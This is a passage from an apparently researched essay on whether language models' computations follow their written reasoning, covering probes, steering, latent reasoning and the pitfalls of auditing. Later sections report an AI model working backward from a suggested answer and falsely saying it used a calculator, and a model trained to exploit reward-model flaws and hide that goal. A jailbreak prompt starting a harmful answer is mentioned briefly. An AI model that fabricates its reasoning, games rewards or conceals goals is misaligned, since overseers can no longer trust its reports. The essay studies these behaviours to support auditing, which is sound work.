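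*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a different rule. Its annotator must back every edge with a quotation, leave out uncertain edges and avoid correcting the content. Suppose a model writes, "The digits of 84 add up to 12, so it is even." This rule includes the edge because the text presents the first claim as support for the second. A rule that required the premises to be sufficient for the conclusion would exclude it. An auditor looking for bad steps needs a graph of the support claimed in the text, and can then judge each edge separately.

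### How reliably annotators label the edges

Repeated labelling shows how consistent an annotator is, but a language model could make the same mistake every time. Xiong and colleagues do not report comparing their edges with human judgements.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people independently annotate each of 31 written solutions, using eight labels for nodes and fourteen for edges. Some edges join a premise to its result, while others join a plan to the step that carries it out, or a claim to an expression of doubt about it. The annotators agreed very closely, scoring 0.919 for edges on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

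However, the annotators were all co-authors, and they received text that one of them had already divided into nodes, so the score doesn't measure disagreement about how to divide the text. Many of the remaining disagreements about edges came from differences in how people labelled the nodes. For instance, one person labelled "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X" as reasoning and another labelled it as planning, which changes the label of the edge to the next step.

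The best language model did less well, scoring 0.646 against the human edges on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary edges and has a maximum of 1. When Lee and colleagues corrected 30 automatically produced graphs by hand, the original versions scored 0.869 against the corrected ones. The two sets of text differ, but part of the gap may arise because people accept plausible edges they wouldn't have drawn themselves.

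*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports 85.3% agreement between a language model's edge labels and a majority vote of people. The test used only three written solutions, all from the same model. The paper also selected the edges by the labels the language model had given them, so the result is better evidence about those labels than about edges the language model missed.

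### Two graphs of one solution

The argument about 84 is short enough to show how annotators can reasonably differ. Suppose a model writes:

1. 84 is even, so it is divisible by 2.
2. Its digits add up to 12, so it is divisible by 3.
3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, it is divisible by 6.
4. Indeed, 84 = 6 × 14.

One annotator makes each line a node and treats the last line as a check of the result:

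```
line 1 ──┐
         ├──> line 3 ──> line 4
line 2 ──┘
```

Another annotator makes each claim a node and treats the last line as a separate argument for the answer:

```
84 is even ──────────────> divisible by 2 ──┐
digits add up to 12 ─────> divisible by 3 ──┼──> divisible by 6 <── 84 = 6 × 14
2 and 3 have no common factor ──────────────┘
```

The first graph has four nodes and three edges, and the second has seven nodes and six edges. The edge between the answer and the multiplication also points in opposite directions in the two graphs. The first annotator follows the order of the text, as Lee and colleagues do by allowing edges only from earlier nodes to later ones. The second draws the edge from the multiplication to the answer, because 84 = 6 × 14 proves that 84 is divisible by 6.

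The difference matters if the solution contains a mistake. Suppose line 2 gave the digit sum as 13. In the first graph, everything after line 2 depends on the mistake, but in the second, the multiplication still provides a sound argument for the answer.

Stricter instructions settle some of these choices but not all. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* requires a sufficient set of steps for the final answer, with no unnecessary ones. Line 3 alone meets this requirement, and so does line 4 alone, but choosing line 4 removes the first three lines from the derivation. The solution also never states that a number is divisible by 3 if its digit sum is. Dalvi and colleagues would want this rule in the tree because a young child wouldn't know it, but *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* forbids annotators from adding facts that aren't in the text.

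## Whether the computation follows the reasoning graph

To ask whether a model's computation follows a reasoning graph, we can turn the graph into a causal model. Each claim becomes a variable, and each step becomes a function that computes one variable from others. In the long multiplication of 7 × 49, the claim "the carry is 6" becomes a variable for the carry, which depends on the product 7 × 9. The computation follows the graph if three conditions hold:

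1. Every intermediate claim has an internal variable that holds its content.
2. These variables directly influence one another where the graph has edges, and nowhere else.
3. Changing a variable has the effect that the reasoning requires. If we replace the carry 6 with 5, the next value should become 28 + 5 = 33, and the answer should become 333.

A model can meet the first condition without the others, by representing a variable that doesn't influence its answer. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe Llama-2 models that reliably recalled the entity linking the two halves of a question but often failed to use it in the second half. In a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, that entity would be Texas.

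A match is always with one particular graph, as when the parity network follows the tree but not the chain.

### A transformer that climbs a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reports a close match between the computation and the reasoning graph in a small transformer trained to find paths through trees. Each prompt lists the edges of a tree with 16 nodes, then names a goal and the root. The transformer writes the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. The first step is hard because the transformer must already pick the branch that leads to the goal.

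A person would probably work backwards. If the goal is node 9, its parent is 4, the parent of 4 is 7, and the parent of 7 is the root, then the first step from the root is to 7. The transformer does much the same. It has six layers with one attention head each. In layer 1, the head copies each parent's name to the position of its child, so the position for 9 also holds 4. It also copies the goal to the last position. In each later layer, the head finds the edge whose child is the node reached so far and copies that edge's parent to the last position. That position therefore receives 4 in layer 2, 7 in layer 3 and the root in layer 4. With six layers, the transformer can climb five edges.

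The transformer wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Brinkmann and colleagues checked the mechanism with causal scrubbing, replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. For paths of up to five edges, the transformer kept close to 100% of its performance, as expected if the heads pass on only those nodes.

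A head that did nothing would pass this test too. But each layer has only one head, and information about the goal's ancestors can reach the last position only through these heads, so they can't all be doing nothing. This is strong evidence for the first two conditions. The third would require a further test: swapping in a different ancestor and checking that the next step changes to match.

On longer paths, the transformer can't reach the root by climbing from the goal alone, so it also climbs from other nodes in parallel, using the positions of tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. Later layers can then join a stretch from A to B held at one position with a stretch from B to the goal held at another. Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote these extra positions with values from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little on paths of five, and a clear effect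 on longer ones.

As a fallback, the transformer's last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children unless they are leaves, since a leaf that isn't the goal can't lead to it. A long path in a 16-node tree leaves few nodes for other branches, so this guess is often right. The guess corresponds to a different reasoning graph, in which an inference from evidence replaces a deduction. The same network can therefore follow the backward derivation on one tree and guess on another, and give the right answer both times.

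This was one network on an artificial task, and the detailed analysis covered only prompts that listed the edges from the leaves upwards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, report a similar result in a three-layer transformer trained on two-step chains such as "a leads to b, b leads to c". The first layer joins each pair, and each later layer takes one step. They also show that an untrained eight-layer transformer with suitably chosen parameters can take seven steps. In both studies, the computation can follow the reasoning step by step only because the chain has fewer steps than the network has layers.

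### Eight steps in three layers

Many tasks have far more steps than a transformer has layers. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that takes in one symbol at a time and updates its state after each:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here σ_t is the symbol at step t, q_t is the state after it, and δ is the update rule. The obvious reasoning graph is a chain with one claim per step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can find the states after T symbols with a number of layers that grows only as log T. It does this by combining the updates with each other before working out any state, as in the pairwise grouping of reshufflings.

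Suppose a lift serves three floors. "Up" and "down" move it by one floor, except that "up" does nothing on floor 3 and "down" does nothing on floor 1. The lift starts on floor 1 and receives eight commands: up, up, up, down, down, up, down, up. After each command, it is on floor 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2 respectively.

A transformer can instead work out where each group of commands would take the lift from every possible floor:

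| Layer | Commands | From floor 1 | From floor 2 | From floor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 (up, up) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3–4 (up, down) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5–6 (down, up) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 7–8 (down, up) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last row gives the right answer, floor 2, after three layers.

If the network also has to output the floor after every command, each position does the same for the commands up to that point. The floors after the seventh and eighth commands then both first appear in layer 3, so the network can't have computed the later floor from the earlier one, although the step-by-step reasoning does. A probe would find a variable in the network for every claim in the chain, but many of the reasoning graph's edges are missing from the computation.

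The table is itself a valid derivation, with claims like "the first four commands take the lift to floor 2 from anywhere", so the computation differs only from the chain. For some tasks, the network can be even shallower. Liu and colleagues show that one layer is enough for parity. Attention adds up the bits, and the MLP checks whether the total is odd. If five of eight bits are ones, the only intermediate result is the total, 5, and the network does not compute the running parities.

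These proofs show what a transformer can do. Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best trained network was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Liu and colleagues don't claim that these networks use the constructions in the proofs. But the networks' limited depth is evidence that they don't follow the chain of state updates one step at a time. A pass through 16 layers goes through at most 32 components in succession, so it can't update the state 100 times in a row unless single components do several updates at once.

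Knowing which derivation a network uses also helps predict its mistakes. A network that counts ones should do badly on counts that were rare in training. The parity networks did lose accuracy when sequences were longer than in training or had a different proportion of ones. Recurrent networks, which update a state one symbol at a time, stayed at 100% accuracy. So did transformers trained to write out each state and to give more weight to recent tokens.

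### How language models track state

Interventions also support the doubling pattern that Li and colleagues found with probes in models trained to follow reshuffled objects. They ran a model on a sequence and on an altered copy in which only the first reshuffling was different. In the run on the altered copy, they restored the original activations for a stretch of positions at the start of one layer's sequence, and checked whether the original answer came back. A short stretch was enough in early layers, but the length needed grew exponentially in later layers, as one would expect if the effect of the first reshuffling moves along the sequence in jumps that double in length.

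In the models that computed the parity of the swaps first, the activations for the six orders of three objects form a triangular prism. One direction separates even from odd, and the position within the triangle narrows down which order it is. On sequences longer than those in training, these models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full order wrong. We would have no particular reason to expect this failure from a model that updated the order one reshuffling at a time.

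Training history influenced which method a model learned. Pythia models already trained on ordinary text mostly used pairwise grouping alone, while those trained from scratch mostly computed parity first. Training the ordinary-text models on parity before the full task consistently switched them to the parity-first method. A person would write the same reasoning graph for the task in all these cases, so we can't tell from the graph which method a given model uses.

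The evidence from larger language models is mixed. Pan and colleagues describe intervention studies in which early layers identify the intermediate entity in a two-step question and later layers use it, as in the reference reasoning graph. They also describe shortcuts, which are direct associations between the first and last entities that skip the intermediate one. In one cited study, performance fell by nearly a factor of three once such shortcuts were removed. A model may therefore follow the two-step graph for some questions but not for others of the same form.

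### A probe that finds a step the network never took

Most attempts to find reasoning graphs in large models rely on probes, which test only the first condition. The parity network shows how a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose we test the network only on inputs where x4 is 0. The output then equals r3, the parity of the first three bits, because a fourth bit of 0 doesn't change the parity. A probe trained on the output node recovers r3 with perfect accuracy, and a probe trained on shuffled labels fails, so the first probe seems to have found a real step of the chain.

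But the network computes p and q and combines them, as always. The value of r3 is present only because it happens to equal the answer. On the input 1011, r3 is 0 and the output is 1, so the probe is wrong. It is right on eight of the sixteen inputs.

An interchange intervention wouldn't expose the mistake on the restricted inputs. If we copy the whole hidden state from one input into another, the output becomes the first input's r3, which is what the chain predicts when x4 is 0. The same problem could arise with word problems. If the delivery charge is always zero, the subtotal equals the total, and a probe for the subtotal may find only the final answer.

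### Probing for the whole graph

In *LLMs Think with DAGs* (directed acyclic graphs), Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) tried to recover entire reasoning graphs from activations. Their main dataset, ProofWriter, consists of simple facts and rules, with a proof for each question that serves as the reference reasoning graph. They also used school maths problems, with graphs that GPT-5 mini extracted from worked solutions, and programming problems, with graphs they derived from correct programs.

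In one of their examples, the facts include "Fiona is cold", and the question is whether Fiona is nice:

| Claim | Follows from | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | given | 0 |
| Fiona is green | cold | 1 |
| Fiona is young | green | 2 |
| Fiona is smart | green, young | 3 |
| Fiona is red | smart | 4 |
| Fiona is nice | green, red | 5 |

Zhong and colleagues trained three probes to predict the depth of a claim, the distance between two claims, and whether two claims are adjacent (joined by an edge in either direction). They define depth and distance by the longest path, so the distance from "green" to "nice" is 4, even though an edge joins them directly.

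For each claim, they ran the model on the facts and rules followed by that claim alone, and averaged the activations over the claim's words to get a vector z. The depth probe is a single weighted sum, w · z. The other two probes use a weighted sum of the absolute differences |z_u − z_v| between the vectors for two claims, u and v. To rebuild a graph, they took the most promising edges and pointed each from the shallower claim to the deeper one.

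The probes worked best in the middle layers, around layer 25 in Qwen3-14B, and they worked better in larger models. Zhong and colleagues also applied them while models were writing their answers. The recovered graph became more accurate as the text grew longer in runs that ended in a correct answer, but it hardly improved in incorrect runs.

Three controls did much worse than the probes. One gave the model the claim without the facts and rules, another used only which words occurred, and the third shuffled the correct depths and edges among the claims. The activations therefore contain information that depends on the surrounding facts and rules, and the probes' performance can't be explained by the wording of a claim or memorised training data alone.

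However, this information may be much simpler than a graph. In the test data, 5,425 of the 6,026 pairs of claims that are one level apart (90%) are joined by an edge. These 5,425 edges make up 82% of all edges between claims up to five levels apart. If we knew only the correct depths and joined every pair of claims one level apart, we would get an F1 score of about 0.86 on pairs up to five levels apart. (F1 penalises both missing and false edges and has a maximum of 1.) A good reconstruction could therefore come mostly from an ordering of the claims, with little information about which claim supports which. A fair control would rebuild the graph from the predicted depths alone.

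Simple cues may also distinguish the depths. For example, only the given facts, not the derived claims, appear word for word in the prompt. The first control can't rule out this cue, because removing the facts and rules removes it too. But the cue wouldn't separate "green" from "red", so it could explain only part of the result.

The main probing test also supplies each claim to the model, so it shows how the model represents "Fiona is young" when somebody else has written it. The model might not compute that claim when answering on its own. Probing the model's own mentions of the claims avoids this problem, but those claims are already in the written reasoning.

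### Steering towards the correct graph

Zhong and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the model's answers improved. They took 121 questions Qwen3-4B had answered incorrectly and 121 it had answered correctly. They kept the first 384 tokens of each answer and had the model write the rest three times, giving 363 runs per group.

Before the model continued, they located its own mentions of claims from the proof. At those positions in layer 21, they added a small change that made the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. The size of the change was at most 0.1% of the size of the activations. In some conditions, they repeated this later in the answer. The numbers of correct answers were:

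| Steering after | Originally wrong (of 363) | Originally right (of 363) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47 | 332 |
| 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 | 336 |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 | 334 |

On the questions the model originally got wrong, every steered condition beat the baseline in all three rounds of runs. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the graph structure affects the model's behaviour, as well as being readable from its activations. Steering along the probes' directions shouldn't help if the model doesn't use those directions.

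But the steering used the correct proof to choose which mentions to change and in which direction. The improvement therefore shows that the model can benefit from information about the correct graph, but leaves open whether it uses such a graph when nobody supplies one.

The improvement might not depend on the graph. The answers are "true" or "false", so anything that makes a model switch from a wrong answer will make it right. The stable results on the originally correct questions are some evidence against this explanation, but those answers may have been harder to change. The steering changes were also very small, and the unsteered runs already include the variation from writing the answer again, so a random change of the same size might have no effect.

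Zhong and colleagues compare steering only with no steering, so their results can't decide between these explanations. Three controls at the same positions, with changes of the same size, would help:

| Control | If it works as well as the correct graph |
|---|---|
| A change in a random direction | Any small disturbance helps |
| A graph with the same claims in the wrong order | Pushing along the probes' directions helps, whatever the graph |
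| A graph with the correct depths but some wrong edges | The order of the claims helps, and the edges add little |

The third control is the most relevant to whether the model uses edges. If the correct graph beat all three controls, the model would at least be sensitive to which claims support which. Showing that it follows the graph would require changing a single claim or edge and correctly predicting which later conclusion changes. For example, after an intervention replaces "Fiona is green" with "Fiona is not green" inside the model, it should no longer be able to derive "young" or "nice" from the rules in the example.

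### Reasoning steps without words

Some recent models reason in several rounds without writing words. They feed the last activation back in as the next input, instead of turning it into a token as an ordinary model would. Each round is a latent reasoning step. The causal structure is easier to study in these models because the steps come in a fixed order and an experimenter can overwrite any of them.

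In theory, latent steps suit graphs with parallel branches. Xu and Sato (2026) prove in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that latent steps can work through a graph of operations one level at a time, so the number of steps grows with the graph's depth. Their corresponding method for written reasoning performs one operation at a time, so the number of steps grows with the graph's size. The lift example combines commands seven times, on three levels, so it would take about seven written steps but only about three latent ones. The proof assumes a large enough network with suitable parameters, and doesn't show that trained models work this way.

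In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models trained with two methods, Coconut and CODI, each applied to three language models with up to four billion parameters. The trained models used six latent steps. The researchers set one step to zero, let the change affect the later steps, and counted how often the final answer changed. On school maths problems, the answer changed in roughly 10–20% of cases or more for several models. On common-sense questions, the rate was mostly below 10%. Some steps mattered more than others, and the stronger models were less sensitive.

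If each step held one indispensable claim, removing it should change the answer much more often. The low rates are therefore some evidence against a simple chain of claims, but later steps might recompute what was lost, as in self-repair. Zero is also an unusual value that may cause errors of its own.

To trace the influence between steps, the same researchers zeroed step t and measured how much this changed the answer probabilities at a later step s. They did the same for written reasoning, which they divided into at most six segments. The strongest influences in written reasoning usually ran from one segment to the next, while those in latent reasoning often skipped steps. In the Coconut models, they often ran from an early step straight to the last.

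The published drawings show only the strongest arrow leaving each step and omit weak ones, so they couldn't show a result that two later steps both use. The difference between written and latent reasoning doesn't depend on the drawings, because it also appears in summaries of the full data. But the measurements are total effects, which include influence passed through intermediate steps. If each step influenced only the next and the answer became readable only at the end, zeroing step 1 would have its largest measured effect at step 6, and the drawing would show an arrow that skips four steps. Measuring direct effects would avoid this problem.

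The meaning of each step is also uncertain. On yes-or-no questions where repeated runs had given both answers, the researchers estimated the support for each answer at every step in two ways. The probabilities for a fixed answer sentence strongly favoured one answer from early on. A separate readout of the same activations showed considerable support for both answers until the last step. An auditor could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the model had settled on an answer before the last step, depending on which measure they used.

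Swapping latent steps between problems with known intermediate results would be more informative. One of the maths problems says that Ernesto is 11, and that in three years Jayden will be half Ernesto's age. The solution goes from Ernesto's age in three years, 14, to Jayden's age then, 7, and finally to Jayden's present age, 4. If a latent step holds the 14, replacing it with the matching step from a problem where Ernesto will be 20 should change the answer from 4 to 7, because half of 20 is 10, and subtracting three years gives 7.

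## How confusing the graphs misleads an audit

An auditor of a language model, such as a regulator, a customer or a researcher at the company that built it, wants to know why the model gives certain answers but often has evidence about only one of the graphs. Barez and colleagues list false confidence, caused by partial or incorrect understanding, as one risk of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. Four inferences can easily produce this confidence, because each treats evidence about one graph as if it settled a question about another.

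### Sound steps and a different method

After checking a model's written reasoning, an auditor might argue:

1. Every written step is correct, and together the steps lead to the answer.
2. A model that writes a correct derivation of its answer got the answer by that derivation.
3. So the model computed its answer by these steps.

The second premise is false. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a counterexample from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, Haiku answered 95. When asked how it got this, it answered that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

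That is a correct derivation, but the attribution graph for the answer has two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum and the other finds its last digit:

```
near 36 + near 60 ──────> sum near 92 ───┐

├──> 95
ends in 6 + ends in 9 ──> sum ends in 5 ─┘
```

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two results together determine the answer. The written explanation has a different shape:

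```
6 + 9 = 15 ──┬──> last digit 5 ───────────────┐
             │                                ├──> 95
             └──> carry 1 ──> 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 ──┘
```

The carrying method and the graph that Lindsey and colleagues describe both include the sum of 6 and 9. Carrying makes the tens digit depend on the sum of the ones, but the graph has no carried 1.

This graph belongs to a replacement model, but Lindsey and colleagues confirmed part of it in Haiku itself. The feature for "ends in 6 + ends in 9" is also active when Haiku completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "ends in 9 + ends in 9", the year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature sets the last digit, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 = 18 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 = 15 does. A better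 test would use a feature for "ends in 2 + ends in 3", which also gives a last digit of 5 but carries nothing. On 36 + 59, carrying would then give 85, while the parallel paths would still give 95.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes another method. It reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add two numbers by combining their positions on it. Interventions support this account too. These models may add differently from Haiku, or the helix could be a more detailed description of something like Haiku's two paths, since a position on a helix has one part that repeats with every turn and another that keeps growing.

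### When the answer depends on the text

Haiku explained itself only after answering, so the explanation could not have helped to produce 95. But a model that writes its reasoning before the answer may need that text for problems that are too long to solve in a single forward pass.

Researchers test this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. They can insert a mistake, remove or paraphrase steps, or make the model answer before it has finished reasoning (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*). If large changes make no difference, the answer probably didn't depend on the text.

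In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted a flawed step halfway through Qwen 3-4B's reasoning about requests to a music assistant, some of them harmful or hateful. They measured how closely the activations at each step pointed in a direction that separates unsafe requests from safe ones. The activations shifted for many steps after the inserted step in "hard" cases, where such mistakes made the model's performance much worse, but only slightly and briefly in "easy" cases.

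Some of this contrast follows from how Li and colleagues sorted the cases, since an output can't change unless some activations change. But the length of the shift suggests that in hard cases the model built on the altered text instead of recovering from it. They acknowledge that a model can pass such a test and still use reasoning it doesn't write down.

A model can also depend on a written step that it chose in order to reach a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and mentioned that a person had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. In the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. When they suggested other answers, Haiku's written reasoning consistently arrived at those. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Haiku gave the correct answer whatever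 they suggested.

Changing the written 0.8 would probably change Haiku's final answer, so this reasoning might pass a test that inserts mistakes into it. The multiplication would be a real step in getting the answer, but the 0.8 it starts from did not come from calculating a cosine.

### A mismatch is not yet a lie

Haiku doesn't carry the 1, but concluding that it lied about this would be the opposite error. On a common definition, lying means asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive. The addition case provides no evidence of such a belief or aim. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. Haiku may have no access to the method it uses to add.

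Asked about the same cosine without a suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though it could have missed one. The researchers call this answer bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making claims without regard for whether they are true.

To show that a model lied, an auditor would need evidence that it represented the true account while writing the false one, and that this representation helped produce the false one. A model that Marks and colleagues trained comes closer to meeting this standard. Its training encouraged it to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning those flaws. It then concealed this goal when asked about it. But even such a penalty might only teach a model to avoid a topic.

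An auditor can reject a model's explanation without deciding whether it is a lie. For example, Haiku's account of how it does addition is wrong about the method it uses.

### Strong paths and reasons

Suppose the auditor looks inside the model instead and finds a strong path from one feature to the answer:

1. This path contributes more to the answer than any other.
2. Whatever contributes most to an answer is the model's reason for it.
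3. So this feature was the model's reason.

The second premise fails because a weak path can also decide the answer. Marks and colleagues' model had learned about supposed flaws in reward models, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the best soup ingredient, it answered "chocolate". The path from the features for reward-model flaws was quite weak, much weaker than the paths from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs. Yet suppressing the flaw features changed the answer to "vegetables".

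Suppose "chocolate" scores 5.0, with 4.5 from recipe features and 0.5 from flaw features, and "vegetables" scores 4.8. Removing the flaw features lowers "chocolate" to 4.5, so "vegetables" wins. Removing the recipe features would also change the answer, so the answer depends on both paths. The actual experiment pushed the flaw features below zero, which is a stronger change than removing them and may exaggerate their importance.

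The premise also confuses causes with reasons. A feature can cause an answer without supporting it, just as a brain lesion can cause beliefs without giving the person any reason to hold them. For example, a feature that represents herbs in a recipe might cause a model to suggest adding chocolate, even though the presence of herbs is no reason to add it.

An auditor can respond by dropping the word "reason" and claiming only that the feature influenced the answer. This is a much better claim, and interventions on the original model can establish it. It is also often enough, since someone who wants to know whether a hidden goal affects a model's answers doesn't have to decide whether the goal counts as a reason.

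### A passed test and other mechanisms

A causal test can itself lead to overconfidence:

1. The proposed mechanism predicts how the answer will change after a certain swap.
2. The answer changes as predicted.
3. If a mechanism passes such a test, no other mechanism contributes to the answer.
4. So the proposed mechanism is the whole explanation.

The third premise fails in a case where the swap worked. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Replacing its Texas features with California features changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, as one would expect if Haiku finds the state first and then the capital. But they also found a shortcut alongside this two-step path. If Austin normally gets a score of 3 through Texas and 2 through the shortcut, the swap gives Sacramento 3 and leaves Austin with 2. The answer still changes, so the test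 doesn't reveal the shortcut.

The result of an experiment can also depend on what the experimenter holds fixed. In another case, a trick prompt got Haiku to begin a harmful answer, but Haiku broke off and refused at the start of a new sentence. Lindsey and colleagues set the features for new sentences to zero. Haiku still mostly refused directly when they froze the attention patterns, but it continued the harmful answer when they let attention respond to the change. Someone who ran only the frozen version would have thought that these features weren't needed for the refusal.

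A defender of the argument could also remove the mechanism and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, nothing else in the model is enough to produce the behaviour on those inputs, but other mechanisms may still contribute, and they may be enough on different inputs. If the behaviour survives, the cause may be self-repair.

### Having every weight

Auditors often ask for access to a model's weights, another name for its parameters. This access is very valuable, but it can encourage the following argument:

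1. The auditor has every weight and can record every activation.
2. The computation graph, together with its functions, is a causal model of the forward pass.
3. Anyone who has a causal model of an answer knows what caused the answer.
4. So the auditor knows what caused the answer.

The first two premises can both be true, but the third fails because one can have a causal model without knowing which of its variables matter or what they represent. Anthropic has every weight of Haiku, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. In the cosine case, they could not explain why Haiku attended to the suggested answer.

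An auditor with full access to a model can settle any specific question about it by changing an input or an activation and running the model again. This is a major advantage over auditing from outside, but each run tests only one change to one input, and the auditor still has to think of the right question. The weights also don't show which inputs people will send or what other software does. If a filter rejects some loan applications before the model runs, no experiment on the model will reveal those rejections.

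### Predicting errors from attribution graphs

Tracing causes by hand is slow, so researchers have also trained classifiers on attribution graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, which replaces the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and builds an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. A classifier then uses summary statistics of each graph, such as the number of active features, their average activation and the density of the edges, to predict whether the step is wrong.

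The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a random wrong step gets a higher error score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The two tasks below are artificial arithmetic problems and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems:

| | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the graph classifier | 92.47% | 70.17% |
| AUROC of the best other method | 76.45% | 62.55% |
| Correct steps flagged when 95% of wrong steps are caught | 37.09% | 79.61% |
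| Share of all steps that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.6% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors. But on GSM8K, a classifier that catches 95% of the wrong steps also flags about 79.6% of the correct ones. In a typical set of 1,000 steps, 66 are wrong and 934 are correct. The classifier would catch about 63 of the wrong steps and flag about 744 correct ones, so only 7.8% of the steps it flagged would be wrong, compared with 6.6% of steps picked at random. A lower detection target would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors. The paper presents the method as a scientific tool and says that it requires too much computation for routine checking.

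The classifier also doesn't recover the inference in a step. Its inputs contain no claims, so it can't check whether 14 follows from 5 + 9. Leaving out the statistics about the graph's shape lowered the AUROC on arithmetic only to 90.89%, so the classifier hardly depends on how the arrows are arranged either. A classifier trained on arithmetic reached only 57.04% on GSM8K, and one trained on true-or-false expressions reached 44.37%, which is worse than guessing. A method that checked whether premises support a conclusion should transfer better.

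The researchers also built each graph at the last token of a step, so it traces the computation that predicts the next token after the model has written the step. A wrong number in the text could change the later activations, and the classifier may partly detect this effect of the error rather than its cause. When the researchers used the last token before the step, the AUROC fell to 85.95% on arithmetic but stayed about the same on GSM8K, so some signal exists before the model writes the error.

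To look for causes, the researchers changed individual features in two examples. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 and answered 105. When they set a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer to zero, the model instead wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. For −(5 + 4 × 9), the model originally answered −42, and amplifying a multiplication feature changed its answer to the correct −41.

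These examples show that the features influence what the model writes next, but they are weaker evidence about why it made the mistakes. In the first example, only one addition and one multiplication remained, so blocking the multiplication left little except the correct step. The same change might well cause an error where multiplication should come next. Testing this would require making the change on many correct and incorrect steps and counting the results.

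### Comparing written steps with circuits

Shen and colleagues try to detect unfaithful written reasoning by comparing it with the model's computation. Their method has five steps:

1. In each sentence, select a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change what follows.
2. Build a small attribution graph around these tokens, and use a neural network to compress it into a list of numbers. This is the "internal" description of the sentence.
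3. Average the model's activations over the sentence at one layer, and convert the result to the same format. This is the "external" description.
4. Make one graph of all the sentences from the internal descriptions and another from the external ones.
5. Measure how much the nodes and edges of the two graphs differ. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

This seems to compare the computation with the reasoning graph, but the edges have a different meaning. If x_i is the description of sentence i, the edge from sentence i to a later sentence j has the weight

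A_ij = [j = i + 1] + λ max(0, cos(x_i, x_j))

before rescaling. The first term is 1 if j comes directly after i and 0 otherwise. The second measures how similar the two descriptions are, and λ sets its importance. In the argument that 84 is divisible by 6, this rule joins "84 is even, so it is divisible by 2" to the next line, about the digit sum, although neither line supports the other. The "external" graph also comes from activations, so the method really compares two summaries of the model's internals.

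On four datasets, the method agreed with human labels for 69–78% of the written reasoning. A language model that judged only the text scored between 52.9% and 73.7%, so the internal information seems to help. However, the labels record observable signs of unfaithfulness, such as a justification that seems to follow the decision. Training makes the distance small for reasoning labelled faithful and large for the rest, so the distance partly reproduces the annotators' judgement. Those annotators would have had little reason to doubt Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59.

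### An invented audit of a lending model

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. For each application, the model writes its reasons and then "approve" or "decline", always choosing the most probable token. An auditor wants to know whether the model uses the applicant's postcode, and tests it on 1,000 applications.

The model's written reasons discuss income, debts and missed payments but never mention postcodes. The auditor finds that these reasons support the decisions, which shows that the model can justify its decisions without the postcode but is only weak evidence about whether the postcode influenced them.

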